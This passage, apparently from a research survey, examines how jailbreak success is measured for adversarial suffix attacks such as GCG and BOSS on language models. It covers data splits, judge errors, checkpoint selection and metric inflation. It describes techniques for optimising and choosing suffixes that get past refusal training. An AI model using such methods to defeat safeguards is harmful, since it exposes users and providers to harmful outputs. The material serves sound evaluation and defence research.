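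For their universal attack, they optimised one suffix on the first 50 requests of each of four benchmarks: AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct, another collection of harmful instructions. They then computed the ASR on the same requests. Over the four benchmarks, the ASR was 12.5% on Llama-2, 25.5% on Falcon, 30% on MPT, 37.5% on Vicuna and 52% on Mistral.

These ASRs were measured on the training requests. They show that one suffix can work on many requests, which saves computation for an attacker who knows in advance what to ask. They don't show whether it works on other requests, although Biswas and colleagues describe the suffixes as generalising over multiple prompts. Even on the training requests, the shared suffix did worse than separate suffixes on four of the five models, including Falcon, where it succeeded on about half as many requests.

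Taking the first 50 requests can also leave out whole categories. The index lists in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* show that JailbreakBench is ordered by category, with ten requests in each, so its first 50 requests cover only five of its ten categories.

Biswas and colleagues had four suffixes for each model, one per benchmark. They could have run a held-out test without further optimisation by trying each suffix on the other three benchmarks. They would only have had to remove the requests that the benchmarks share.

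### How a held-out set can mislead

If a held-out request is a rewording of a training request, success on it is weak evidence that the suffix works on new requests. Suppose 30 of 100 held-out requests are rewordings, and a suffix succeeds on 90% of them but only 50% of the other 70. The held-out attack success rate is then 62%, which overstates the suffix's 50% success rate on new requests.

Stratifying by category doesn't prevent a request and its rewording from landing on opposite sides of the split, because both usually belong to the same category. Moving to another benchmark may not help, because the benchmarks overlap. It is safer to group similar requests before splitting and put each whole group on one side. Software that compares the meaning of sentences can propose the groups, and a person can check the doubtful pairs.

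Near-duplicates *within* the held-out set cause a different problem, because they make the result look more precise than it is. If $n$ requests come in groups of $m$, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the set is worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent requests. For 100 requests in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, that is 33. An ASR of 84% then has an interval of roughly 68% to 93%, instead of 76% to 90%.

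Requests from one benchmark share a style and recurring topics. A random split puts the same style and topics in both the training and held-out sets, so a high held-out ASR may only apply to requests in that style.

Basani and Zhang (2024), in *GASP*, tested attacks on 100 harmful prompts from outside the attacks' training distribution. Most attacks scored lower than in their original papers, and Basani and Zhang think the new test set is the likely reason. GASP trains a language model to write a readable suffix for each request, so its suffixes are not universal, but the comparison between test sets is still informative.

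That explanation cannot apply to GCG, which optimises a new suffix for each prompt and so has no training set. On Llama-2-7B, GCG broke 46% of a sample of AdvBench prompts but only 5% of the new ones, according to Basani and Zhang's own judge. AdvPrompter, which does train a model to write suffixes, fell from 21% to 1% with one attempt per prompt. Since both fell sharply, most of AdvPrompter's drop could come from harder prompts rather than a failure to generalise. Difficulty also depends on the attack. PAIR, which has a language model rewrite the request in ordinary prose, broke 4% of the AdvBench prompts and 7% of the new ones. A per-prompt attack used to check difficulty should therefore be as similar as possible to the universal attack. For a universal suffix trained with GCG, the obvious choice is per-prompt GCG.

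Basani and Zhang built GASP's training data from 519 instructions, which they describe as coming from AdvBench, and used all of them at some stage of training. Their AdvBench test therefore probably repeats training requests. On Llama-2-7B, GASP succeeded at the first attempt on 24% of the AdvBench test prompts and 9% of the new ones.

Requests are no longer held out once their results influence which suffix the evaluator reports. For open models not used in the search, Zou and colleagues reported the highest ASR that any of three suffixes reached on the 388 test requests. For the commercial models, they reported the better of two suffixes optimised on Vicuna. They chose the suffix within each run by its training loss, which is harmless, but they chose between runs by test results, which inflates the reported ASR. The 47.4% on GPT-3.5 is not inflated in this way, because it comes from the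 only suffix they optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco together.

An evaluator can also choose the suffix on the test set less visibly, by trying several suffix lengths, target openings or numbers of steps and keeping whichever gives the best held-out ASR. This applies even if each run produces only one suffix.

### Training, validation and test sets

The remedy is to divide the requests into three sets:

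- The search optimises the suffix on the *training set*.
- The evaluator uses the *validation set* for every choice that depends on results, such as which checkpoint to keep, which of several runs to report and which settings to use.
- The *test set* stays untouched until there is one final suffix, and its ASR is the one to report.

HarmBench's official split of 100 validation and 410 test requests already provides most of this. An evaluator can train on some of the validation requests and use the rest to choose a suffix. At least 300 of the test requests are text-only, which is enough for a confidence interval of about ±6 percentage points on the attack success rate.

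JailbreakBench has fewer requests to split. Taking three training, two validation and five test requests from each category gives sets of 30, 20 and 50. An ASR of 50% on the test set has an interval of 37% to 63%, which is too wide to distinguish most of the attacks in this section. If the evaluator needs more precision, it is better to move some validation requests to the test set than to merge the two sets. A small validation set ranks candidates unreliably, so the evaluator may choose a weaker suffix, but the test ASR is still a fair estimate for that suffix.

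If the evaluator changes the attack after seeing a disappointing test ASR, the test set has become a validation set, and measuring the revised attack's test ASR requires fresh requests. Publishing the requests in each set lets other researchers look for duplicates and test their own suffixes on the same split. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* does this with index lists.

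## Deciding whether a response counts as a success

Even with a careful split, the ASR depends on the judge that labels each reply. A judge can count a failed attack as a success (a false positive) or miss a successful one (a false negative). Evaluators use four main kinds of judge: a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained for the task, a general language model with a written rubric, and a person who reads the replies.

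### Refusal phrases

The simplest judge searches the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts a success if it finds none. This takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same reply. But it counts gibberish, answers to a different question and unusually worded refusals as successes, and it misses replies that apologise and then comply.

Suffix attacks are especially hard for this kind of judge to score because their loss covers only the opening of the reply. A model can agree in its first sentence, which the loss rewards, and then refuse in words that aren't on the list or stop addressing the request.

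Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, scored replies during GCG runs with StrongREJECT, a classifier that rates harmfulness from 0 to 1. The replies fell roughly into three groups: refusals, compliant replies that were incomplete or irrelevant, and harmful answers. Phrase matching counts the second group as successes. On Llama-3.1-8B, refusals became rarer as the search went on, but the other replies did not become more harmful.

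Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *ASETF* how much the scoring method can change the ASR. They used GCG to train a universal suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 25 AdvBench instructions, and scored the replies with both a phrase list and GPT-3.5. The ASR was 88% by phrase matching and 61% by GPT-3.5. Random-token suffixes scored 27% and 13%, respectively.

GPT-3.5 is not a reliable standard either. It was instructed to judge whether the text was harmful or offensive, not whether the model had carried out the request. These models are also old, but Akar's 2026 results, described above, show the same pattern, with phrase matching giving much higher rates than HarmBench's classifier.

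### Classifiers and language models with a rubric

A trained classifier, such as HarmBench's, is a language model fine-tuned on labelled replies. An evaluator can instead give an ordinary chat model a rubric and use it to judge the replies. This approach needs no training and is easy to adapt.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared HarmBench's classifier and three small chat models with the majority verdict of three people on 596 replies. Gao's precision and recall figures imply these counts:

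| Judge | Real successes counted | False positives | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 270 | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 2 | 3% |

The same replies therefore give an ASR from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The classifier found 97% of the real successes but also counted 16% of the failures as successes. The chat models made fewer false positives but missed far more of the real successes. Gao did not tune the rubric, and larger models may do better, so the low figures do not necessarily apply to other judges of this kind.

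A larger model can also err in the other direction. In *Activation Surgery*, Jenny, Dentan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to sort replies into refusals, unrelated answers and actionable ones. Its refusal and unrelated labels were reliable, but it often labelled vague replies as actionable. They used it only as a first filter and made the final decision by reading the best candidates themselves.

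The tone of a reply can also mislead these judges. Gao added a refusal sentence to the start of otherwise unchanged harmful replies. The three chat models then reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct "harmful" verdicts, while the classifier reversed 0.4%. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Combining several judges reduced the problem but did not remove it.

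### Human reading

People can follow a reply that changes direction halfway, but they are slow and make mistakes too. Two annotators checked 80 of the altered replies in Gao's study and disagreed on five. In two of those five, the added refusal had misled one of the annotators.

Human labelers also need a definition of success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) counted partial compliance as harmful and ignored whether the instructions would work. Jenny and colleagues required a substantive, actionable answer. A reply with a few vague steps could be a success under the first definition and a failure under the second, so an ASR based on human labels should be published with the definition used.

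### Judges under attack

Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four open models under several attacks, including GCG, and compared them with the verdicts of four automated judges. The judges' average accuracy was below 60%, when guessing would give about 50%. One of the judges was HarmBench's classifier, which was 90% accurate in Gao's test.

The way they chose replies probably explains much of this difference. To save labour, they labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful, which removed most plain refusals, the easiest replies to judge. Their result therefore shows that judges struggle to separate real successes from apparent ones, not that they are near chance over all the replies in an evaluation.

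It is also unclear what share of StrongREJECT's positives were correct. Schwinn and colleagues describe 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. They may have swapped the harmful and harmless counts, so the share could be 22% or 78%.

Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

### What false positives do to an ASR

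Suppose a suffix succeeds on 20 of 100 requests. The judge counts all 20 successes but also counts 10% of the 80 failures as successes. This adds 8 false successes, so the reported ASR is 28%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula for the expected ASR with one reply per request:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

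Here $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts, and FPR is the share of failures that it counts. With a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 10%, the formula gives:

| True ASR | Reported ASR | Share of reported successes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 34% |
| 20% | 28% | 71% |
| 50% | 55% | 91% |
| 80% | 82% | 98% |

False positives matter most when the attack is weak, because there are more failures to mislabel as successes. A suffix that doesn't generalise at all could still have a measured ASR of 10% on held-out requests. With the error rates of HarmBench's classifier in Gao's test, its measured ASR would be 16%, and a true ASR of 20% would be measured as 32%.

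Gao suggests multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of reported successes that are real. In the worked example, 28% times 71% gives the correct 20%. But precision depends on how often the attack succeeds, as the last column shows. Gao measured a precision of 83.5% on a set of replies in which 45% were successes. Applying that precision to the reported 32% would give 27%, well above the true 20%.

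Solving the formula for the true rate avoids this problem:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

In the example, this gives (0.28 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.20. The evaluator has to estimate both error rates from human labels, preferably on replies from the same attack and model. The sample must include replies that the judge marked as failures, so that the evaluator can estimate how many successes the judge missed.

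### Settings that change the replies

Even a perfect judge would give different ASRs under different generation settings, such as the length of the reply. Mazeika and colleagues found that measured ASR falls as the model generates more tokens. One possible reason is that a short limit cuts off the reply after an agreeable opening, before the model refuses or changes the subject. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that judges' error rates may also vary with length.

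The number of replies per request can matter more. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues ran per-prompt GCG for 250 steps on 100 HarmBench requests and sampled replies at a temperature of 0.7, at which the model sometimes picks less probable tokens. They counted a request as broken if StrongREJECT scored any of the sampled replies above 0.5:

| Model | One reply | 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
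| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after a compliant opening | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with the Circuit Breakers defence | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks more robust than Llama 3.1 with one reply per request and less robust with 50. Some of the increase in ASR from sampling more replies doesn't come from the suffix, since sampling 50 replies from Llama 3.1 without one succeeded on 46% of the requests. So an evaluator who subtracts the ASR without a suffix, as Meade and colleagues do, needs to use the same number of replies for both measurements. More replies also give the judge more chances to produce a false positive.

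The effect of temperature on attack success rate (ASR) depends on the number of replies sampled per request. When Chouldechova and colleagues tested Llama-2 without suffixes under 49 decoding settings, the ASR with one reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The ASR with 49 replies rose with temperature, because more requests gained a small chance of success. A request with a 5% chance of success per reply has a 92% chance of at least one success in 49 independent replies.

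When a language model is the judge, its temperature can also affect the measured ASR. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave ten harmful verdicts in a row. For one black-box attack, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut this stricter ASR from 86% to 32%. The exact size of the effect is doubtful because they used only ten prompts and describe the 54-point change in their introduction as an increase in the ordinary ASR. Repeating the judgement made no difference at temperature zero, which is a good reason to use that setting.

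The chat template and system prompt affect both the search and the test. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with small changes in implementation. The ASR was 77% with the template recommended by Meta, the model's developer, and 85% with the default template in the Hugging Face library. Storing the model's weights at lower numerical precision reduced the 77% to 71%, and removing the system message reduced it to 47%. These figures count success at any step of the run, so they aren't comparable with the ASR of a final suffix.

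### Comparing universal and per-prompt suffixes

The results of Wang and colleagues show why a comparison needs a single judge. On Llama-2, they report the following ASRs for GCG:

| Suffix | Phrase matching | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt | 90% | 61% |
| Universal | 88% | 61% |

The two attacks have almost equal success rates when the same judge scores both. But if one paper used phrase matching to score the universal suffix and another used GPT-3.5 to score the per-prompt attack, the universal suffix would seem 27 points better. If the judges were swapped, it would seem 29 points worse.

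The near-equality is doubtful evidence. Wang and colleagues also report perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model. Its mean and spread are identical to two decimal places for the per-prompt and universal suffixes, on both models they tested. Different suffixes are very unlikely to match this closely, so some figures may have been copied from one table to the other.

Attacks being compared must also use the same decoding procedure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2023 comparison on Llama-2-13B-Chat, in which an attack that only varies the decoding settings scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The same classifier judged both attacks, but the first was scored on the best of 392 replies per request and GCG on a single reply. Even if each reply has only a 1% chance of success, 392 independent replies give a 98% chance of at least one success.

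Using the same judge for two attacks can still make the comparison unfair, because the judge may make different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models with a true ASR of 50%. A judge that is 80% accurate on both reports 46% for one and 60% for the other, because its errors on the first are mostly missed successes and its errors on the second are mostly false positives. They also suggest that gibberish suffixes may cause confused replies that judges mistake for compliance. Universal and per-prompt suffixes may not confuse a model equally often, so an evaluator should hand-label a sample of replies to each kind.

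## Choosing one suffix from an optimisation run

A GCG run of 500 steps produces 500 checkpoints, and the evaluator has to choose which one to test and report. Neighbouring checkpoints differ by at most one token, but the first and last suffixes may share no tokens and may have very different ASRs.

### Four rules and the data they use

| Rule | Data it uses |
|---|---|
| Report the last step | None, if the evaluator fixes the number of steps in advance |
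| Report the lowest training loss | The loss on the training requests, on the model used in the search (the source model) |
| Report the highest validation ASR | The model's replies to the validation requests, and a judge's verdicts on them |
| Stop early | Replies to the training requests or the validation requests, depending on the stopping condition |

Reporting the suffix from the last step prevents researchers from picking a favourable result. But that suffix may not be the best of the run, even by the loss that the search minimises. GCG moves to the best of the swaps it has sampled, even if they are all worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next, and the run may end on such a step.

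Choosing the suffix with the lowest training loss avoids this and takes almost no extra computation, because the search already computes the loss. Zou and colleagues did this in their transfer experiments, keeping the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 steps. If the search adds requests gradually, the evaluator has to recompute the losses over the full training set, for the reason given earlier.

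The rule works only if suffixes with a lower training loss tend to have a higher ASR on new requests. This relationship can fail in several ways because the loss covers only the opening of the source model's replies to the training requests.

### Overfitting to requests and overfitting to a model

A universal suffix overfits when further optimisation improves its results in training but makes them worse on new requests or a new model.

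A suffix that overfits the *training requests* relies on their wording or topics. A suffix that overfits the *source model* relies on quirks of that model which other models don't share. More varied requests should help with overfitting to requests, and running the search on several models at once should help with overfitting to a model. An evaluator can tell the two apart by measuring four ASRs at the same checkpoints:

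| | Source model | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Training requests | Training ASR | Falls if the suffix overfits the source model |
| New requests | Falls if the suffix overfits the training requests | Falls if the suffix overfits either |

Several of the suffixes that Meade and colleagues tested worked well on new requests but poorly on new models. A high held-out ASR on the source model is therefore no reason to expect transfer to other models, and a suffix that transfers poorly may still work on new requests.

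### Does a lower loss mean wider success?

Zou and colleagues compared loss with transfer over a run that trained one suffix on 25 requests and four models, two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco. In the first half of the run, the loss fell steeply and the attack success rate on black-box models rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and that success rate started to fall. Zou and colleagues read this as a sign of possible overfitting and noted that fewer steps would sometimes have given better transfer. Since they kept the lowest-loss suffix, an earlier checkpoint might have given higher transfer rates than some they report.

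The transfer tests used new requests as well as new models, so the curve can't show which kind of overfitting took place. But the paper's other results suggest that the suffix overfitted to the source models. In the single-model runs, the finished suffixes worked on new requests almost as often as on training requests, so 500 steps of search had not tied them closely to the training set. This evidence is indirect because it comes from different runs. The curve also shows only one run, so part of the fall could be chance.

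In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) report the more surprising result that GCG suffixes with a higher loss worked better on new requests. While testing a defence against transferred attacks, they took 15 suffixes, each optimised on one request, and tried them on 29 new requests to an undefended Mistral-7B. Suffixes with a loss of 1.5 or more succeeded in 71.3% of attempts, compared with 46.3% for those with a lower loss. The researchers suggest that the low-loss suffixes had overfitted to their own requests.

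This difference depends on few suffixes. The overall rate of 51.3% implies that only three of the 15 suffixes had a high loss. One of the three succeeded on 27 of the 29 requests, and the other two averaged 60%.

Differences between the source models and between the original requests could also explain this result. The 15 suffixes came from five source models, including Mistral, and any suffix optimised on Mistral had an advantage in this test whatever its loss. A loss can stay high because the original request was difficult, and a suffix that makes some progress on a difficult request may be stronger than one that fully succeeds on an easy request. So this comparison between runs is weak evidence about which checkpoint to keep within a run.

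A second experiment by Wertheizer and colleagues is more relevant. They optimised suffixes on ten requests to Mistral-7B for different numbers of steps, then tried them on eight other requests to the same model:

| Steps | Average loss | ASR on other requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.94 | 30.0% |
| 25 | 2.40 | 31.2% |
| 50 | 1.88 | 32.5% |
| 100 | 1.55 | 35.0% |
| 200 | 1.38 | 33.8% |
| 500 | 1.06 | 36.2% |

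The source model and the tested model are the same here, so any overfitting would have to be to the requests, and there is no sign of that. The last 490 steps raised the ASR by about six points, which is five successes if each suffix was tried once on each of the eight requests. Most of that optimisation did not help with other requests, but it did no visible harm. In their main text, Wertheizer and colleagues say that high-loss and low-loss suffixes carry over at similar rates, which fits this experiment better than the 71.3% and 46.3%.

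The table starts at 10 steps, so some of the 30% may be requests that Mistral would have answered without a suffix. On Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, less than 1% of attempts on other requests succeeded, and Wertheizer and colleagues attribute Mistral's higher rate to its weaker safety training.

*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* gives better evidence of overfitting to the training set. Its universal suffix was optimised on only ten training prompts, and lengthening it from 20 tokens to 30 cut the held-out ASR to 45.5%.

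This attack, Checkpoint-GCG, tests defences against prompt injection, not refusals. The hidden instruction tells the model to print a fixed word, and the attack succeeds if the reply begins with that word, which is also the target of the loss. A low loss on a given prompt therefore predicts success much better than it does for a harmful request, where the model can agree in its first sentence and then refuse. That makes the change of prompts a more likely cause of the fall in ASR. A longer suffix might also be harder to optimise, so the case for overfitting would be strongest if the longer suffixes still worked on all ten training prompts.

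The "checkpoints" in the attack's name are saved states of the model during its defensive training, not of the suffix. The search starts with an early, weakly defended state and uses the suffix it finds there to start the attack on the next state. If no suffix succeeds on all ten training prompts at some state, the search carries forward the suffix with the lowest average loss on those prompts. The choice at each state therefore depends only on the training prompts.

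A defence can also deliberately break the link between loss and success. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models to steer loss-guided searches towards certain rare tokens that don't lead to harmful answers. They ran GCG against a defended Qwen-2.5-7B, with an attacker who knew all the trap tokens. The average loss fell from 1.190 after 1,000 steps to 1.070 after 2,000 and 0.952 after 4,000, but the ASR was 0% each time.

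Du and colleagues don't count a jailbreak as a success if they can trace it by its trap tokens. This rule could exclude real successes, but it probably doesn't explain these zeros, because in a related test the attacker who knew all the trap tokens avoided them completely.

More likely, the loss never fell far enough. If 0.952 is an average per token, a ten-token target opening would have a probability of about 1 in 14,000, so the attack would probably fail. The result shows that a falling loss doesn't guarantee any success, at least on a model designed to resist the search, but a suffix with a very low loss might still have worked.

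### Choosing with the source model alone

An attacker who plans to use a suffix on someone else's model may be unable to test checkpoints on that model, and then has to choose one using the source model. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative to choosing by average loss, as part of a search method called BOSS.

They argue that the average gives too much weight to requests the suffix has already broken. The loss on such a request is still above zero, so the search can keep lowering the average without breaking anything new. For example, lowering the loss from 0.3 to 0.1 on each of 15 broken requests reduces the total loss by 3. Lowering the loss on one unbroken request from 4 to 1 also reduces the total by 3, but may break that request.

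The BOSS rule first computes the coverage of each candidate suffix $s$, which is the share of the $m$ training requests whose loss is at or below a threshold $\tau$:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{\mathcal{L}_j(s) \leq \tau\}$$

It sets aside any candidate whose coverage is too far below the best. It then ranks the rest by a weighted sum of two losses and picks the lowest:

$$S(s) = \lambda_1\,\bar{L}_{\text{mean}}(s) + \lambda_2\,\bar{L}_{\text{hard}}(s)$$

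Here $\bar{L}_{\text{mean}}$ is the average loss over all the training requests and $\bar{L}_{\text{hard}}$ is the average over the half with the highest losses. The bars mean that the rule rescales each average to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates.

As an example, take four training requests and count a request as covered if its loss is at most 1. A suffix with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.3 has an average loss of 0.90 and covers three requests. Another with losses of 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 has an average of 0.95 and covers all four. Choosing by average loss selects the first suffix, which probably fails on one request. The coverage test rules it out, unless the rule allows coverage to fall short by a quarter of the requests.

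The rule uses only losses on the training requests, computed on the source model, so it needs no replies, judge or validation requests. Xiao and colleagues query other models only after they have chosen the final suffix.

BOSS also replaces one long run with ten short ones and continues the four most promising. It then chooses from 14 suffixes, ten from the ends of the short runs and four from the ends of the continuations. The total is still 500 steps. BOSS uses the same selection rule to decide which runs to continue and to choose the final suffix.

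Xiao and colleagues trained suffixes on 20 HarmBench requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested them on 200 others. They also tried versions of BOSS that use the new rule for only one of the two choices and the average loss for the other. These are the held-out ASRs on Llama-2-7B-Chat itself, averaged over three runs, for GCG and two later variants of it:

| Attack | Original attack | BOSS, new rule for continuing only | BOSS, new rule for final choice only | BOSS, new rule for both |
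|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7% | 55.0% | 65.2% | 78.7% |
| I-GCG | 29.8% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 66.8% |
| GJO | 64.3% | 76.8% | 62.8% | 82.7% |

Selection seems to matter more than breadth, which the paper's title emphasises. The first and last of the three BOSS columns differ only in the rule that picks the final suffix from the 14 candidates. Picking it with the new rule instead of the average loss raises the attack success rate by 23.7 percentage points for GCG (from 55.0% to 78.7%), 15.0 for I-GCG and 5.9 for GJO.

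Xiao and colleagues did not test BOSS with the average loss for both choices, a test that would have shown the effect of breadth alone. If the effects of the two choices add up, that version would reach 41.5% with GCG (55.0 + 65.2 − 78.7), slightly below the original attack. It would reach 42.0% with I-GCG, well above the original, and 56.9% with GJO, below the original. On this rough estimate, breadth alone has no consistent effect.

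Results on other models showed the same pattern. For GCG, the average ASR over seven of them was 52.5% with the original attack, 57.0% with only the new rule for continuing, 66.6% with only the new rule for the final choice, and 69.7% with both. Some of the published averages don't match the rates for individual models, including one given as 64.1% when those rates average 58.7%. But for GCG, the new rule for the final choice raises ASR more than the new rule for continuing, whichever averages are used.

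Breadth still matters, because a selection rule needs different suffixes to choose from. Xiao and colleagues also varied the number of starting runs while keeping the total at 500 steps. Several runs generally gave better transfer than one, and transfer often peaked at around ten runs. However, more runs give the rule more candidates, so this test doesn't separate the effect of breadth from that of selection either. Applying the rule to the checkpoints of one long run would show how much selection can improve transfer without breadth.

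The ASRs are hard to compare with those of other studies because Xiao and colleagues use a template that puts the adversarial tokens before the request and adds an instruction to begin the reply with the target opening, which may account for some of the successes. They also repeated the comparison with Yi-1.5-9B-Chat as the source model, where BOSS raised GCG's held-out ASR from 70.5% to 81.0%. The caption of the table reporting these results describes the standard deviations as placeholders, so readers can't tell how much the results varied between runs.

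### Validation ASR and early stopping

An evaluator who can query the tested model can choose the checkpoint with the highest validation ASR. This measures success on new requests directly instead of inferring it from the loss, but it takes more computation. Testing 500 checkpoints on 50 validation requests takes 25,000 replies, each with a verdict from the judge. Testing every 25th checkpoint takes 1,000 replies.

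With a small validation set, you can also pick the wrong checkpoint. Suppose two checkpoints have true ASRs of 60% and 50%, and their results are independent. On 50 requests, the weaker one will do at least as well as the stronger one about 18% of the time. Training loss is a reasonable way to break ties, or to shortlist checkpoints before generating any replies. The reported ASR still comes from the test set.

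The validation data should match the claim being tested. Testing a suffix on new requests to the source model can reveal overfitting to the training requests, but not to the model itself. To choose a suffix for transfer to other models, an evaluator needs validation models that were not used in the search, and a separate set of models for the final test.

Early stopping can mean ending the run as soon as the suffix works on all the training requests. This saves computation and leaves less time to overfit, but it depends on the judge that checks for success during the run, because a false success ends the search while it has steps left. Du and colleagues tested AutoDAN, an attack that evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm and stops when a reply contains no refusal phrase. On their defended models, between 96% and 100% of the successes it reported were false. They had trained those models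 to give harmless replies that don't look like refusals, so false successes should be less common on ordinary models.

Another option is to stop when the validation ASR hasn't improved for a set number of checks, and keep the best checkpoint so far. With validation models as well as validation requests, this might have detected the decline that Zou and colleagues saw in the second half of their run. The number of checks shouldn't be too small, because the ASR may dip and then recover.

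Comparisons between attacks need to use the same rule for selecting each attack's suffix. In the GCG experiment with BOSS, changing only the final selection rule moved the held-out ASR by 23.7 points. If an evaluator took a single-request suffix from the last step but chose a multi-prompt suffix by its validation ASR, a gap of that size could come entirely from the selection rule rather than the number of training requests.

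## Measuring maximum attack success over steps, suffixes and attempts

An evaluator can test every checkpoint of a run, rather than one chosen in advance, and summarise the results in one number. Two common summaries are the ASR of the best checkpoint and the share of requests that at least one checkpoint breaks. Papers have called both "attack success rate", although the two can differ widely on the same run.

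### Four summaries of the same run

Suppose a run produces checkpoints $s_1$ to $s_T$ and the evaluator tries each one on every request in a set $D$. Let $c_t(r)$ be 1 if checkpoint $s_t$ succeeds on request $r$ according to the judge, and 0 otherwise. The final-step ASR uses only the last checkpoint:

$$A_{\text{final}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{r \in D} c_T(r)$$

The mean ASR averages over all the checkpoints:

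$$A_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{r \in D} c_t(r)$$

The maximum ASR over steps is the ASR of the best single checkpoint:

$$A_{\text{max}} = \max_{t}\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{r \in D} c_t(r)$$

Any-step success is the share of requests that at least one checkpoint breaks:

$$A_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{r \in D}\;\max_{t}\, c_t(r)$$

The last two formulas differ only in the order of the average and the maximum. $A_{\text{max}}$ takes the average first, so it uses the same checkpoint for the whole set, whereas $A_{\text{any}}$ takes the maximum first, so each request can have its own checkpoint.

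Any-step success, $A_{\text{any}}$, is never below the maximum, $A_{\text{max}}$, because every request that the best checkpoint breaks counts towards both. The two are equal only if the best checkpoint breaks every request that any other checkpoint breaks. The maximum is never below the final-step ASR, because the last checkpoint is one of the candidates, and never below the mean, because no average exceeds its largest term.

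Here is an example with five requests and four checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Request 5 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | yes | – | – | – | – | 20% |
| Step 200 | yes | yes | yes | – | – | 60% |
| Step 300 | – | yes | – | yes | – | 40% |
| Step 400 | – | yes | – | – | – | 20% |
| Any step | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | 80% |

The final-step ASR is 20%, the mean is 35%, the maximum is 60% and any-step success is 80%. No single suffix in this run succeeds on four of the five requests, so an attacker would have to send at least two, those from steps 200 and 300, to reach 80%.

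A per-prompt attack has a separate run for each request, so $c_t(r)$ is the suffix at step $t$ of that request's own run. If an evaluator counts a request as broken when its run succeeds at any step, the result is $A_{\text{any}}$. Stopping each run at its first success gives the same number. This number should not be compared with a universal suffix's maximum. If the verdicts in the table came from five per-prompt runs, the evaluator would report 80%, while the maximum for a universal run with the same verdicts would be 60%.

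Papers don't name these measures consistently. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one large comparison of jailbreaks used "Top-1" for a measure like any-step success, while the paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer attack used it for the ASR of the best single template. They propose "Top" for measures that allow a different attack on each request and "Best" for measures of one universal attack.

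### How chance inflates a maximum

Suppose all the checkpoints are equally good and each has a true ASR of 50%. On 100 test requests, their measured ASRs will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The maximum picks the luckiest checkpoint. If the results of the $T$ checkpoints are independent, its expected value is about

$$p + z_T\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the true ASR, $n$ is the number of requests and $z_T$ is the expected largest of $T$ draws from a standard normal distribution. This is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.25 for 50 and 3.04 for 500. With a true ASR of 50%, the expected maximum is:

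| Test requests | 10 checkpoints | 50 checkpoints | 500 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 65% | 72% | 79% |
| 100 | 58% | 61% | 65% |
| 400 | 54% | 56% | 58% |

Results from real checkpoints are correlated, because neighbouring suffixes are almost identical and tend to break the same requests. If every pair of checkpoints had a correlation of $\rho$, the excess would be multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, so the expected maximum over 500 checkpoints on 100 requests would be about 58% instead of 65%.

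The winning suffix succeeded on 65 of the 100 requests, so the 65% figure is correct for that set. It is wrong only as an estimate of how often the suffix works on new requests.

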